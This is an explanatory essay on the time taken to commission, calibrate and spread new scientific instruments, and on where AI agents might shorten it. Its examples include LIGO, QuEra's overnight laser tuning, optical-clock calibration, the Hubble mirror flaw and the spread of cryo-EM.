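LIGO was inaugurated in November 1999. In October 2000 the team first got a complete detector into "lock", the state in which control systems hold the mirrors steady enough for laser light to build up between them. The first scientific run, in August and September 2002, lasted 17 days. The detectors reached their design sensitivity in time for a long run that started in November 2005, five years after the first lock. By then they were roughly a hundred times as sensitive as in the 2002 run.

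Ground motion was one cause of the delay. At the site in Livingston, Louisiana, logging and passing trains shook the detector so much that it often lost lock during the working day. In the run that ended in January 2004, it collected data only about a fifth of the time. The team spent much of that year installing hydraulic supports, originally meant for LIGO's successor, that sense the ground's motion and counteract it. In the next run, in early 2005, the Livingston detector collected data about three-quarters of the time.

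The laser also caused problems by heating the mirrors. They absorb a little of the light, and the heat changes how they bend the beam. Engineers had allowed for this, but some mirrors at the other site, in Hanford, Washington, absorbed more than expected. The team replaced one, cleaned another and used an additional laser to warm the mirrors in a pattern that cancelled the distortion. The earlier control problems had partly hidden the heating, because the team could study it properly only after the detector ran steadily at higher power.

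In between, the team removed many smaller sources of noise, including electronics and sound. It could sometimes study one source before removing a louder one. Physicists can shake a mirror mount or play a sound at a known strength, measure how much reaches the output, and calculate how much noise the normal level of disturbance adds. AI could run such tests around the clock and keep the list of noise sources up to date, which might have saved a good part of the five years. It would have saved less time on the hydraulic supports, which people had to build and install. LIGO's daily staff logbooks would be a good place to find out how much time went to analysis and how much to hardware.

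### Pan-STARRS: finish building before you commission

The first Pan-STARRS telescope was a prototype for a planned group of four. Burgett's most important management lesson from it is to finish fabrication and development, as far as possible, before commissioning begins. Many of the same people did both jobs, so each unfinished task took them away from testing. Unfinished parts also make faults harder to diagnose. If an image is blurred while the alignment software is still changing, the fault could be in the mirrors or in the code.

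To align the first telescope, the team used deliberately out-of-focus images of stars to work out how far each optical element was out of place. It needed about two years to perfect this analysis. Burgett, the project's manager, expected the same process to take a few weeks for the second telescope, barring serious hardware problems. Most of the difference comes from having the software ready. Those two years were probably largely labour-limited, and AI that could write and test image analysis quickly might have saved more than a year of them.

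Following the rule strictly would also make the whole project wait for its slowest part. The detectors for the second telescope's camera were late, so the team planned to start with about 25 of the 64. If even those didn't arrive, it could test the telescope with an older camera that had 16 detectors, or with an ordinary video camera. The telescope's acceptance tests therefore didn't have to wait for the new detectors. A sensible version of the rule is to finish whatever a given test depends on and find a substitute for the rest.

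### Connecting devices that already work

AI has made the most visible progress in getting separate devices to work together. Laboratory instruments from different makers usually have different software, so specialists write custom programs to connect them. Anthropic developed its Model Hardware Standard with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia, and released an early version to selected laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026. The company says integration normally takes "weeks, if not months" and that the standard reduces this to "hours or minutes".

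The standard gives each device a driver, a small program with simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". The user adds facts that the code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm, by writing them in ordinary language or answering an AI agent's questions. The driver turns these into a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. An agent can then operate the device directly or write a script that runs it without further reasoning by the agent. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* that the standard also works with other companies' models, but that some existing equipment has no programming interface to connect to.

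The early users' results are impressive, though the work took a little longer than the headline suggests. *Model Hardware Standard*, by the software company noze, summarizes their accounts. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected a liquid handler, a plate reader and a robotic arm, which ran on three computers with incompatible software. They wrote the drivers and the coordinating program in about eight hours, while a supplier usually needs several weeks. If "several weeks" means three working weeks, they were about 15 times faster. A student at the University of Washington connected six instruments in under a week. At Janelia, adding a camera to a microscope that had needed seven separate programs used to take days and now takes minutes.

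The Carnegie Mellon team also tested safety by deliberately creating six problems, including a missing plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. When the team then measured how a response changed with dose, the first plate gave a poor result because the highest concentration was too strong. The agent discarded that plate and ran a new one with a narrower range. Experiments went about three times faster than before, a much smaller gain than in the set-up, presumably because the machines still had to move liquids and take readings.

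AI has improved quickly at this kind of work. In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models*, Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez (2025) used ChatGPT to write programs for an electrical meter and a motorised stage, but people assembled the hardware and, for the main set-up, checked the code at each step. In August 2025, a Claude model working alone got stuck trying to connect to a robot dog. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later, a newer version was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at all the tasks the teams had completed.

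The savings apply mainly to devices that already work. A driver relies on the temperature sensor reading correctly and the arm stopping where its maker says it will. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, notes that a driver can't work out accurate limits for itself or guarantee that the user's description is complete. In a new instrument, the description is often wrong, and finding out where is most of the job. Its devices also need to be connected only about once. If AI cut that work from six weeks to a day on the invented cryogenic instrument, it would save up to six weeks, but the 12 faults would remain.

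### Tuning a laser overnight

One of the early projects comes closer to commissioning. QuEra, which builds quantum computers from individual atoms, needs a laser that holds its frequency to about one part in a trillion. When the laser drifts, an expert takes five to ten minutes to restore it. Four people had spent several months writing a script to do this automatically, and it succeeded 58% of the time.

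According to noze, QuEra then gave the job to four copies of Claude. One proposed an improvement, one wrote it into the script, one ran the script on the real laser, and one read the results and decided what to change. They repeated this hundreds of times overnight. The finished script checks how far the laser has drifted and changes only the controls that matter. In a test with no AI involved, it restored the laser after 695 of 700 artificial disturbances, usually within seconds.

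The agent also tuned 12 interacting control settings. It ran 363 experiments in 16 hours and, on the measure it was optimizing, left about a tenth as much error as a specialist had.

These build-test cycles ran on real hardware, but each experiment took less than three minutes. The agent could change the settings through software and reset the laser without anyone touching it. At 16.5 days per cycle, the same 363 experiments on the cryogenic instrument would take more than 16 years. AI should therefore help most with parts of commissioning where tests are fast and the hardware can be adjusted and reset without manual work, such as focusing a telescope, tuning control loops and adjusting detector voltages. LIGO's early difficulty keeping its mirrors in lock was partly a problem of this type.

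### Finding out what is broken

The evidence on diagnosis is weaker. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of AI model and software on 37 tasks based on real experiments, mostly electrical measurements and microscope images of unusual materials. The agents had five attempts at each task, in which they had to find the instruments, plan the measurements, take the data and work out the answer. They met 70–83% of the criteria for measurement but only 28–46% of those for analysis. Mistakes in operating the instruments accounted for only about 1.5% of the marks they lost.

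Much of the agents' weakness in analysis came from having to do everything in one session. When the researchers gave them clean data and asked only for the analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 46% to 79%, and GPT-5.3-codex from 44% to 81%. Both models date from early 2026 and have stronger successors, so the scores are probably out of date. But the difference matters for debugging, where nobody can give an agent clean data because the quality of the data is in doubt.

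The test was also easier than a real laboratory in one respect, because an agent could score full marks without ever having to question whether the instruments' readings were accurate. The instruments were virtual and mostly replayed recorded data, without the drift or the lingering effects of earlier settings that real hardware has, and none of them was broken.

Reports from working laboratories suggest that AI still struggles with physical faults. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude was moving protein solutions that tend to foam. When bubbles caused an error, it tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more bubbles. Anthropic says researchers had to explain that the fault was physical and not a software bug. Claude then avoided the mistake for the rest of the run, and the team saved the lesson for later use. QuEra likewise found that Claude could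 not diagnose problems with the laser's hardware.

In one encouraging counterexample, a camera at Tetsuwan Scientific, a company that automates biology experiments, detected bubbles in a tube held by a robotic arm. The system looked for other connected machines and suggested spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge. So an agent with the right sensors and some knowledge of the problem can propose a physical remedy. However, new instruments tend to have less familiar faults than bubbles in a tube.

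Automated laboratories still need people to make repairs. The A-Lab at Berkeley makes and tests new materials through the night, and moves from one experiment to the next about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But when a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops, and the robots can't always restart it. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed using the laboratory's cameras. A fault that has to be fixed by hand presumably waits until somebody comes in.

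AI could still reduce the number of cycles without touching the hardware. An agent that controls every device in the cryogenic instrument could test for all 48 hours of each two-day cold period, instead of only during working hours. It could try many more combinations of settings, compare the results with every earlier cool-down and switch off a faulty circuit to look for other faults it was hiding. If switching off the circuit usually revealed a second fault, it would save more time than instant diagnosis. The studies above don't test this, because they use working or virtual devices.

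Builders may be reluctant to leave an agent alone with a new instrument. At QuEra, some experiments stood idle all night because Claude was waiting for permission to take a step it judged slightly risky, and the team preferred this to an agent that was too bold. A mistake with a laser setting usually wastes a few minutes. On an instrument like Roman's camera, a wrong voltage could destroy a detector that took years to make, so losing a night would be minor by comparison. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends emergency stops that work independently of the AI model and a way to rehearse commands before the hardware carries them out. Teams would also have to build and test these safeguards, preferably before commissioning starts.

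## Calibration against known standards

After debugging, an instrument gives steady readings, but nobody yet knows how close they are to the true values. Finding out takes data and skilled analysis. AI could do the analysis quickly, but the most accurate instruments can still need months of data.

### What a calibration establishes

The official vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, divides calibration into two steps (OIML, 2012, quoted in cfmetrologie's *What is a calibration?*). The first step finds how the instrument's readings relate to the values of known standards, and must include the uncertainties of both. The second uses that relation to turn later readings into measurement results.

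Suppose a new thermometer gives 102 millivolts in melting ice, at 0 °C, and 502 millivolts in a bath at 100 °C. If its response is a straight line, the voltage at temperature *T* is *V* = 102 + 4*T*. Then *T* = (*V* − 102)/4, so a reading of 202 millivolts means 25 °C. Metrologists distinguish calibration from adjustment, which is changing the electronics until the display looks right.

The ice and the bath are reference standards, meaning that each has a known value with a stated uncertainty. The lamps inside X-shooter are reference standards for wavelength. Somebody must have checked the bath with a better thermometer, and that thermometer against a still better one, and so on up to the definition of the unit. A result with an unbroken chain of checks like this is called traceable. Each link adds uncertainty, and can add delay if the team has to send a device to another laboratory and wait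 its turn.

Random errors differ from one reading to the next, so averaging many readings reduces them. A systematic error is the same every time or changes in a regular way. If a bath assumed to be at 100 °C is really at 100.2 °C, averaging a million readings will still give the wrong calibration.

Metrologists list every source of error they know about in an uncertainty budget. For the thermometer, the entries might be 0.03 °C for noise, 0.05 °C for drift and 0.10 °C for the bath. If they are independent, they combine to give

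√(0.03² + 0.05² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.12 °C.

Halving the noise would reduce the total only to 0.11 °C, while a bath twice as good would reduce it to 0.08 °C. A team that checks its uncertainty budget can avoid weeks of averaging that would make almost no difference.

### The steps and what sets their pace

The team begins by measuring references across the instrument's whole range, because two points can't show whether a thermometer's response is a straight line. If a line through two points predicts 302 millivolts at 50 °C, a reading of 306 would reveal an error of one degree there. The team would then fit a curve and measure a few more points to check it. A computer can fit the curve almost instantly, but the team has to wait for each calibration bath to settle at a steady temperature.

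Next, the team deliberately varies each suspected disturbance, such as the supply voltage or room temperature, and measures how much the reading changes. Skilled people have to think of the disturbances and design the tests. AI could probably improve the quality of a calibration most at this step, by searching the records of similar instruments and suggesting disturbances the team had missed.

The team also repeats the measurements over weeks or months to catch drift, a slow change in the instrument's response. A year of drift takes a year to observe. Engineers can sometimes speed up ageing by keeping a part hot, but they have to assume that heat causes the same changes as time does.

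The last step is to compare the instrument with an independent one, preferably built by different people and based on a different principle. Only this step can reveal a disturbance nobody thought of, but the independent instrument may not exist yet.

### The averaging limit

When the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the others, averaging reduces the uncertainty by the square root of the measuring time:

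*u*(*t*) = *u*₁ / √*t*,

where *u*₁ is the uncertainty after one second and *t* is the time in seconds. A result ten times better takes a hundred times longer.

Consider a clock whose frequency has a fractional uncertainty of 1 part in 10¹⁵ after one second. To reach 1 part in 10¹⁸, a thousand times better, it must run for 1,000² = 1,000,000 seconds, or 11.6 days. If the team wants to check ten disturbances to that level, one after another, it needs 116 days. (In practice each check compares two settings. That quadruples the time, because each setting gets half the data and both contribute noise, but the comparisons below stay in proportion.)

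A better instrument would shorten the ten checks, but faster thinking would not. Halving the instrument's noise would cut the time to a quarter, or 29 days. Running four identical clocks side by side would save as much time, but someone would have to build the other three, and all four might share a systematic error.

Lower noise shortens clock comparisons. In a real comparison in Boulder, Colorado, physicists connected their optical clocks to an extremely stable laser through 3.6 kilometres of optical fibre, and the random part of the uncertainty fell below 5 parts in 10¹⁸ after two hours. The clock in the example would need 11 hours to reach that level, though the Boulder team first had to build the laser and the fibre link.

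Averaging also stops helping when the instrument drifts. If the example clock drifted by 1 part in 10¹⁸ each day, its frequency would shift by more than 11 parts in 10¹⁸ by the end of the run. Teams deal with this by switching between the instrument and a reference every few seconds or minutes, so that both readings in each pair contain nearly the same drift. This works only if the reference is steady.

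### Fewer and better-chosen measurements

The 116-day total is for a simple plan in which each run gives information about only one disturbance. The team could instead change several disturbances at once, so that each is on for half of the runs and every other disturbance is on equally often in both halves. Twelve combinations of settings are enough for ten disturbances. Every run then helps to measure all ten effects, and the team needs only 11.6 days in total.

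Exaggerating a disturbance can save even more time. If a magnetic field ten times stronger than normal produces a shift ten times larger, the team can measure the shift with a tenth of the precision and divide the result by ten. The measurement then takes a hundredth of the time.

| Plan for ten disturbances | Measuring time | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 116 days | The clock doesn't drift |
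| One at a time, with half the noise | 29 days | Somebody has built a quieter clock |
| All ten in a balanced pattern | 11.6 days | The disturbances don't affect one another |
| Balanced pattern, with half the noise | 2.9 days | Both of the above |
| One at a time, each exaggerated tenfold | 28 hours | Each shift grows in a known way |

Statisticians have known about balanced patterns since the 1940s, and physicists routinely exaggerate disturbances, so a good laboratory would already take well under 116 days. AI might make these methods easier to use everywhere. It could also monitor the data as they arrive and stop a run once the effect is clearly too small to matter.

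If a physicist spends a week analysing each check before starting the next, the one-at-a-time plan takes 186 days. AI that did the analysis instantly would save 70 days, or 38%. If it also chose the balanced pattern, it would save 94%, leaving 11.6 days, all spent measuring. So choosing the measurements well saves more time here than analysing them quickly. These shortcuts don't work for every disturbance, because nobody can make a clock's surroundings ten times hotter, and two disturbances that affect each other can spoil a balanced pattern.

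### When the instrument is better than every standard

Optical clocks are harder to calibrate, because no standard is accurate enough to check them. Since 1967 the second has been defined as the time taken by 9,192,631,770 cycles of the microwave radiation from a particular transition in caesium atoms. An optical clock instead uses a laser kept at the frequency at which atoms of strontium, ytterbium or another element absorb light. That frequency is tens of thousands of times higher than the caesium frequency, so it divides time much more finely. The best optical clocks are up to 100 times as accurate as the best caesium clocks.

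Caesium clocks can't confirm the accuracy of the best optical clocks. LNE-OP's *Optical clocks steering TAI* (2026) reports that a strontium clock in Paris helped to calibrate International Atomic Time, the worldwide average of atomic clocks, for a year from April 2025. The total uncertainty was around 2 parts in 10¹⁶, far larger than that of the best optical clocks. Much of the difference is unavoidable, because the result has to be in caesium seconds, and a frequency in those units can't be known more accurately than a caesium clock can measure it.

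Physicists therefore rely on the other parts of a calibration. They work out an uncertainty budget for the clock from theory and from tests of each disturbance. For example, heat radiation from the surroundings shifts the frequency of a strontium clock at room temperature by about 5 parts in 10¹⁵, and the shift grows with the fourth power of the temperature. Misjudging the temperature by one kelvin would cause an error of about 7 parts in 10¹⁷, which averaging would not remove. To keep this error below 1 part in 10¹⁸, physicists have to know the temperature around the atoms to about a hundredth of a kelvin.

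An aluminium-ion clock at NIST, the American standards institute, had the smallest estimated uncertainty in a timeline by Optics & Photonics News (2026), at 5.5 parts in 10¹⁹. That figure covers only the effects the clock's builders know about. To find the others, physicists compare clocks by dividing one frequency by another, which gives a pure number that doesn't depend on the definition of the second. If two laboratories build the same kind of clock, the ratio should be exactly one after a correction for gravity. Raising a clock by a centimetre makes it run faster by about 1 part in 10¹⁸, so the laboratories have to know their clocks' heights very accurately.

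No theory predicts the frequency ratio of two different kinds of clock well enough to check a measurement of it. The Boulder team measured three such ratios, each with a total uncertainty of no more than 3.2 parts in 10¹⁸, but a constant error in one of the clocks would become part of the measured ratio. Finding that error would require another clock of the same kind, or other laboratories measuring the same ratio. Britain's National Physical Laboratory is building a second ytterbium-ion clock for this sort of reason. *Development of a Second ¹⁷¹Yb⁺ Ion Optical Clock at NPL* (Senaviratne, 2026) reports that the first one has already met the requirement for a validated uncertainty budget, about 2 parts in 10¹⁸.

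### Redefining the second

Optical clocks first outperformed caesium clocks in the second half of the 2000s, but caesium still defines the second. In 2017, a committee of clock experts adopted a roadmap for replacing that definition, according to *Frequently Asked Questions concerning the Redefinition of the Second*, from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). The new definition should immediately be 10 to 100 times more accurate, agree with the old one, and be acceptable to national laboratories and other users. The roadmap has eight mandatory criteria, and Weyers's *Fulfillment for the Redefinition of the SI Second* lists six further conditions on which the laboratories must at least show reasonable progress.

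The General Conference on Weights and Measures, where member states vote on units, decides whether to redefine the second. In 2022 it asked for proposals that would allow a new definition in 2030. *La seconde va être redéfinie d'ici 2030* (Ruher, 2026) reported as the October 2026 conference opened that 2030 was still the aim. A draft resolution for that conference, in BIPM's *Projets de résolution*, called for a proposed definition and a date for putting it into effect to be ready for the 2030 meeting.

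The draft also lists what is missing. The experts have not agreed whether to base the second on one kind of atom or several, or which to use. Some comparisons of optical clocks are noticeably inconsistent. Optical clocks do not yet contribute enough to International Atomic Time, although the draft describes a sufficient contribution as realistic by 2030. A separate BIPM text on the criteria adds that nobody had yet compared clocks of the same type from different laboratories with an uncertainty below 5 parts in 10¹⁸.

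The inconsistencies are the most worrying item because they mean that at least one budget or one link between laboratories is wrong by more than its builders think. BMTA's *Towards a new measurement of the second* describes a project in which laboratories in six countries compared ten optical clocks and measured 38 frequency ratios. With that many ratios, a faulty clock can leave a recognisable pattern, because every ratio that includes it will be off. AI could search for such patterns, go through years of laboratory logs and suggest the most likely causes. Somebody would then have to change the suspected clock and run the comparison again.

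Analysis cannot shorten the wait between meetings of the General Conference, which usually take place every four to six years (罗, 2026, *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, a report on the 2026 meeting). If the laboratories met every criterion in 2028, they would probably still wait until 2030 for a vote. If they narrowly missed the 2030 meeting, the delay could be four years or more. AI's most valuable contribution may be helping them meet the criteria in time for that meeting.

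Most new instruments don't need a new definition of a unit, but some have the same problem as those that do. The builders of a microscope that sees smaller details than any other, or of a detector for a signal nobody has measured before, have to test every effect they can think of and then wait for an independent instrument to check theirs against. Building that second instrument faster would shorten the calibration of the first.

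### Hubble's mirror

The Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror had the wrong shape because the team that made it trusted the wrong reference. NASA launched the telescope on 24 April 1990, and within two months engineers knew that it could not focus properly. *How Hubble Space Telescope failed* (Su, 2016) reports that the mirror caused an average error in the light waves of 0.4 of a wavelength, or about 250 nanometres.

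The contractor had polished the mirror around 1981 using a device called a reflective null corrector. Its two small mirrors and a lens redirect the test light so that a perfect main mirror produces a pattern of straight stripes. Technicians polish wherever the stripes bend until they are all straight. According to NASA, the lens in this device was 1.3 millimetres out of position, so the stripes were straight for a mirror that was too flat away from its centre. The technicians had set the lens's position by bouncing a laser off the end of a measuring rod, but some of the paint had worn off a cap covering the rod, and the laser reflected off the cap instead.

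The surface was smooth to about ten nanometres but roughly two micrometres too low at the edge, so the systematic error was some 200 times larger than the random error. Repeating the test could not have revealed the systematic error, because every repetition used the same misplaced lens.

Two other checks did reveal the error. Rodney notes in *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned* that the reflective device was one of three null correctors. The second, made only with lenses, showed that the finished mirror was wrong. The third, which imitated a perfect mirror to test the reflective device, also showed an error. The contractor's staff dismissed both results because they considered the reflective device the most accurate of the three, which was true of its design. Nobody tested the complete telescope's focus on the ground, which would have been expensive.

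NASA set up an investigation on 2 July 1990. The investigators found the null corrector still in the factory, as the technicians had left it. On 9 August, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that two weeks of tests had shown its spacing was wrong. NASA published *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* that November.

The repair took much longer than the diagnosis. To make correcting optics, engineers had to work out the exact shape of a mirror they could no longer reach, using blurred images of stars. According to lecture slides from the Subaru Telescope, this work began in August 1990. By the spring of 1991, seven teams had used independent methods and met to agree on the answer, whereas the project had relied on a single test in 1981. Astronauts installed the correcting optics in December 1993, three years and seven months after launch.

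AI might have shortened the image analysis by several months, but more than two and a half years passed between the seven teams' meeting and the repair, while engineers built and tested the optics and astronauts prepared for the flight. AI could have saved far more time in 1981, when a system with access to all the test records would probably have flagged that two null correctors disagreed with the third. Tests like those of 1990 might then have settled the matter in a few weeks. But people at the factory had already seen the disagreement and explained it away, so a software warning would have helped only if somebody had the authority to stop work because of it.

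### Automated calibration

Quantum processors are a good place to look for faster calibration because they need so much of it. Each qubit has its own frequency, control pulses and readout settings. These drift from day to day, and many of them affect one another. Physicists call this work calibration, but metrologists would call part of it adjustment, because the aim is both to find settings that work and to measure how well they work.

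Ordinary software already automated calibration before language models could help. Google's 53-qubit Sycamore processor needed about 36 hours for its first automatic calibration in 2019 and about four hours a day afterwards. More recent systems also decide what to measure next. In work published in 2025, physicists at Oxford and elsewhere let a group of language-model agents calibrate a small superconducting processor. The agents planned and ran experiments for hours without help and produced entangled states about as good as those human scientists had made. *When AI meets quantum information* cites new calibration benchmarks as one sign that AI's role in this work is growing.

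In QuEra's overnight tuning of 12 laser settings, the agent needed 363 experiments of about 2.6 minutes each. It beat the specialist, which is the fair comparison. Testing every combination of just three values per setting would have taken 531,441 experiments, or more than two and a half years at the same pace, but no competent physicist would do that. The agent chose its experiments well, but it still had to wait for each one to finish.

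The averaging limit also applies to qubits. Reading a qubit gives only a 0 or a 1, so the team estimates an error rate *p* by counting failures in *N* repetitions. The uncertainty in that estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). Measuring an error rate of one in a thousand to within 10% takes about 100,000 repetitions, or ten seconds at 10,000 per second. Measuring one in a million to the same precision takes 100 million repetitions, or nearly three hours. Checking processors by this direct method therefore takes longer as their error rates fall. Physicists can partly avoid this by repeating an operation many times before each reading, so that small errors build up and become easier to measure.

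AI can also reduce an instrument's downtime. The example clock needs 11.6 days of data, but collecting it takes 23 days if the lasers keep losing their frequency and the clock runs only half the time. Automatic recovery, like the script QuEra's agents wrote, might keep the clock running 95% of the time and cut this to about 12 days. Regular operation is also one of the remaining requirements for redefining the second with optical clocks, and it depends heavily on people being available to restart them at night.

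Some of the remaining work is paperwork. Another draft resolution for the 2026 conference encourages laboratories to use machine-readable calibration certificates. Software could then trace a reading back through every certificate and recalculate the uncertainty whenever one changed. That would save a good deal of labour, but a reference sent away for recalibration would still be out of the laboratory for just as long.

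## Training users and spreading the instrument

Once an instrument is calibrated, its builders can trust its results. Other scientists still need software, access to a machine, someone who can run it and a reason to trust its measurements. AI could speed up some of this work, but much of the time goes on budgets, buildings and waiting lists.

### What other people need

Analysis software is often the first thing missing. Builders finish the control software early because the instrument can't run without it, while a separate group often writes the programs that process the data. These programs usually need several rounds of corrections. Fabricant argues that an instrument has no scientific impact until somebody publishes processed data. He also advises builders to write one manual for users and another for whoever will service the hardware, and to start a paper on the instrument's performance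 within a few months. Nearly all of this work is labour-limited.

Users also need access to a machine, so either a company has to turn the prototype into a product or a shared facility has to let outsiders in. Even simple products can take years. EPFL's *Why do scientific discovery take so long to reach the general public?* describes a pipetting robot that took seven years to reach the market, although one of the company's founders says the technology "isn't really all that complicated".

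An instrument's purchase price is only part of its cost. The National Academies' *Advanced Research Instrumentation and Facilities* (2006) gives figures for a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, used to study the structure of molecules, at the University of Kansas. The spectrometer cost $1.9 million, and new construction for it cost another $900,000. The magnet stands on a slab that is separated from the rest of the building and rests on piers sunk into bedrock to limit vibration. The two people who supported the spectrometer earned a combined $143,000 a year. At constant pay, their salaries would total $3.6 million over its expected life of 25 years, almost twice the purchase price.

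The National Academies say that instruments of this kind need support staff with doctorates, who align and calibrate them, schedule their use, train students and help visitors design experiments. Few universities had a clear policy for paying such staff. Professors usually paid them from several grants, and these arrangements often failed after a year or two. Without such staff, a laboratory can be unable to get good results from a working instrument.

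### How fast an instrument spreads

The share of laboratories using a successful instrument often follows an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The simplest version is the logistic curve,

*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *s* is the share at time *t*, *t*₀ is the time when half the laboratories have adopted the instrument, and *r* is the growth rate per year. Rearranging gives

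ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *r*(*t* − *t*₀).

The left side is −2.2 when the share is 10% and +2.2 when it is 90%, so growing from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/*r* years, or 8.8 years at *r* = 0.5. The earlier growth from 1% to 10% takes 2.4/*r* years, or 4.8 years at the same rate.

When hardly anyone has the instrument, *r* = 0.5 means the number of users grows by about 65% a year. A lower price, easier software, shorter training or a well-publicised discovery can raise *r*. So can a design that fits onto equipment laboratories already own.

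The curve holds only if everyone who wants the instrument can get one. Suppose 500 laboratories could use it and *r* is 1. Going from 50 users to 450 should take 4.4 years, with about 125 laboratories joining each year at the peak. If the manufacturer can build only 40 instruments a year, the same growth would take ten years. Better software would then lengthen the waiting list without bringing in users any sooner.

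### Cryo-electron microscopy after 2012

Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) reveals the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers freeze the molecules in a thin layer of ice, image thousands of copies with an electron beam and combine the faint images into a three-dimensional map. The beam quickly damages the molecules, so the camera has to detect electrons efficiently.

Until about 2010, photographic film recorded better images than digital cameras, which were more convenient but lost detail because they turned the electrons into light first. Typical maps had a resolution of about 10 ångströms (one nanometre), too coarse to place atoms. Many crystallographers, who worked out protein structures with X-rays, dismissed the field as "blobology". In the interview *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, the microscopist Helen Saibil recalls that one of them looked at the image on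 her screen and asked pityingly whether it had gone out of focus.

Direct electron detectors record the electrons themselves. Their developers were testing them in 2009, when *Experimental observation of the improvement in MTF from backthinning* reported that thinning the sensor improved the image. Danev (2020), in *Electrons receive individual treatment with electron-event representation*, dates the first commercial models to around 2012.

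Within about a year, *Ribosome structures to near-atomic resolution from thirty thousand cryo-EM particles* (Bai, Fernandez and colleagues, 2013) reported a map of the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, made with almost a hundred times fewer particles than before. The camera was fast enough to film the particles as they moved under the beam, and the team wrote software to correct for the movement. In August 2014, Kühlbrandt's *Cryo-EM enters a new era* listed several more structures in near-atomic detail, including ion channels and an enzyme involved in making methane.

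Laboratories adopted the new cameras remarkably quickly. Patwardhan (2017), in *Trends in the Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB)*, analysed the public archive of cryo-EM maps and found that direct detectors accounted for 47% of those released in 2015 and almost 70% in 2016. On a logistic curve, this gives

*r* = ln(0.70/0.30) − ln(0.47/0.53) ≈ 0.97 per year,

or about 4.5 years from 10% to 90%. The curve would have passed 10% around 2013 and 90% around 2017. Two points are a thin basis for a growth rate, and they count maps instead of laboratories, so a few productive centres could have raised the share by themselves.

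One reason for the speed is that a laboratory could often add the camera to a microscope it already had, with staff who knew how to use it. Cryo-EM as a whole took longer to spread to new laboratories. The Protein Data Bank, which stores atomic models built from the maps, lists the number of cryo-EM structures released each year in RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*:

| Period | First year | Last year | Average growth per year |
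|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | 29 | 67 | 15% |
| 2012–2019 | 67 | 1,451 | 55% |
| 2019–2025 | 1,451 | 7,240 | 31% |

Growth more than tripled after the detectors went on sale, and has since slowed. In *EMDB*, Turner, Abbott and colleagues (2023) predicted that cryo-EM would overtake X-ray crystallography in annual releases in 2025, but it didn't. RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* lists 17,589 new structures for that year, so cryo-EM supplied 41%.

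These counts also exaggerate the spread to new users, because each project now produces more structures. In 2016 the number of new maps rose by two-thirds, but the number of papers describing them rose by only a quarter. Patwardhan found that five countries produced at least five cryo-EM papers in 2010, and 15 did in 2016. At first, the most detailed work was concentrated in very few places. In 2014 Britain produced eight papers with maps finer than 4 ångströms, and one Cambridge institute, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, also had eight. By 2016 the institute had 15 and the whole country had 22.

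### Shared centres and trained operators

Shared centres helped the method spread beyond its pioneers. The 2015 plan for Britain's centre at the Diamond Light Source, *A national facility for biological cryo-electron microscopy*, allowed five years to reach full operation. The planners wanted the microscopes to run day and night and serve users for about 200 days a year, with applications every six months. They also expected to provide a lot of training, because the analysis software was complicated and often poorly documented.

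The US National Institutes of Health began funding three national centres in 2018. According to *Unraveling atomic complexity from frozen samples*, they offer free microscope time and hands-on courses in preparing samples, collecting data and interpreting the results. Four more centres, founded from 2020, specialise in cryo-electron tomography, a related method for imaging molecules inside cells. *Practices for running a research-oriented shared cryo-EM facility* reports that access was still a bottleneck in 2022, a decade after the detectors went on sale, because of cost and a lack of expertise.

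At the mid-sized facility described in *Best practice*, beginners learn to prepare simple samples, spend 40 hours practising on a basic microscope and take a test before they may use it alone. They can then train on a better one, where they learn to freeze samples and collect data automatically. The 40 hours of practice would fit into one working week, but take ten weeks if a beginner can book the microscope for only four hours a week. Training 40 beginners would take up 1,600 hours of microscope time, about as many hours as one person works in a year.

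A university that wants its own microscope has to prepare a building too. *A cost-effective 200 kV cryo-EM core facility* (Gauvin, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) describes how Montana State University did this. The team raised money from three sources and chose most of the equipment in early 2019. Builders gutted the space and divided it into three rooms, moving pipes and controls out of the microscope room to reduce magnetic interference. They laid cables in the floor and ceiling to cancel the remaining interference. The team also had to choose a version of the microscope that would fit through the existing doorways.

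Montana saved money by buying a 200-kilovolt microscope instead of the usual 300-kilovolt model, and still routinely gets maps finer than 3 ångströms for many proteins. Hardware could become cheaper still. Venugopal, Mobbs and colleagues fitted a new detector to a type of microscope that many laboratories already have (*High-resolution cryo-EM using a common LaB6 120-keV electron microscope*, 2025). A laboratory that can upgrade its own microscope may avoid both the building work and much of the fundraising, so this sort of design could raise *r* more than better training would.

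A centre that has the right microscope still needs skilled people. Eng, Zimanyi and colleagues wanted to add MicroED, a method for studying tiny crystals, at the national cryoEM centre in New York (*Making MicroED Accessible at a CryoEM Center Through Training and Infrastructure*, 2025). They list staff, microscope time, expertise and standard procedures as the obstacles. They responded by training microscopists and crystallographers in each other's methods.

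### Users improve the instrument

Adoption also affects the design of the next instrument. In 1976 the economist Eric von Hippel studied 111 innovations in four types of scientific instrument, including the electron microscope. Users had invented, built and first tested about 80% of those that offered a significant improvement, and manufacturers usually then turned them into products.

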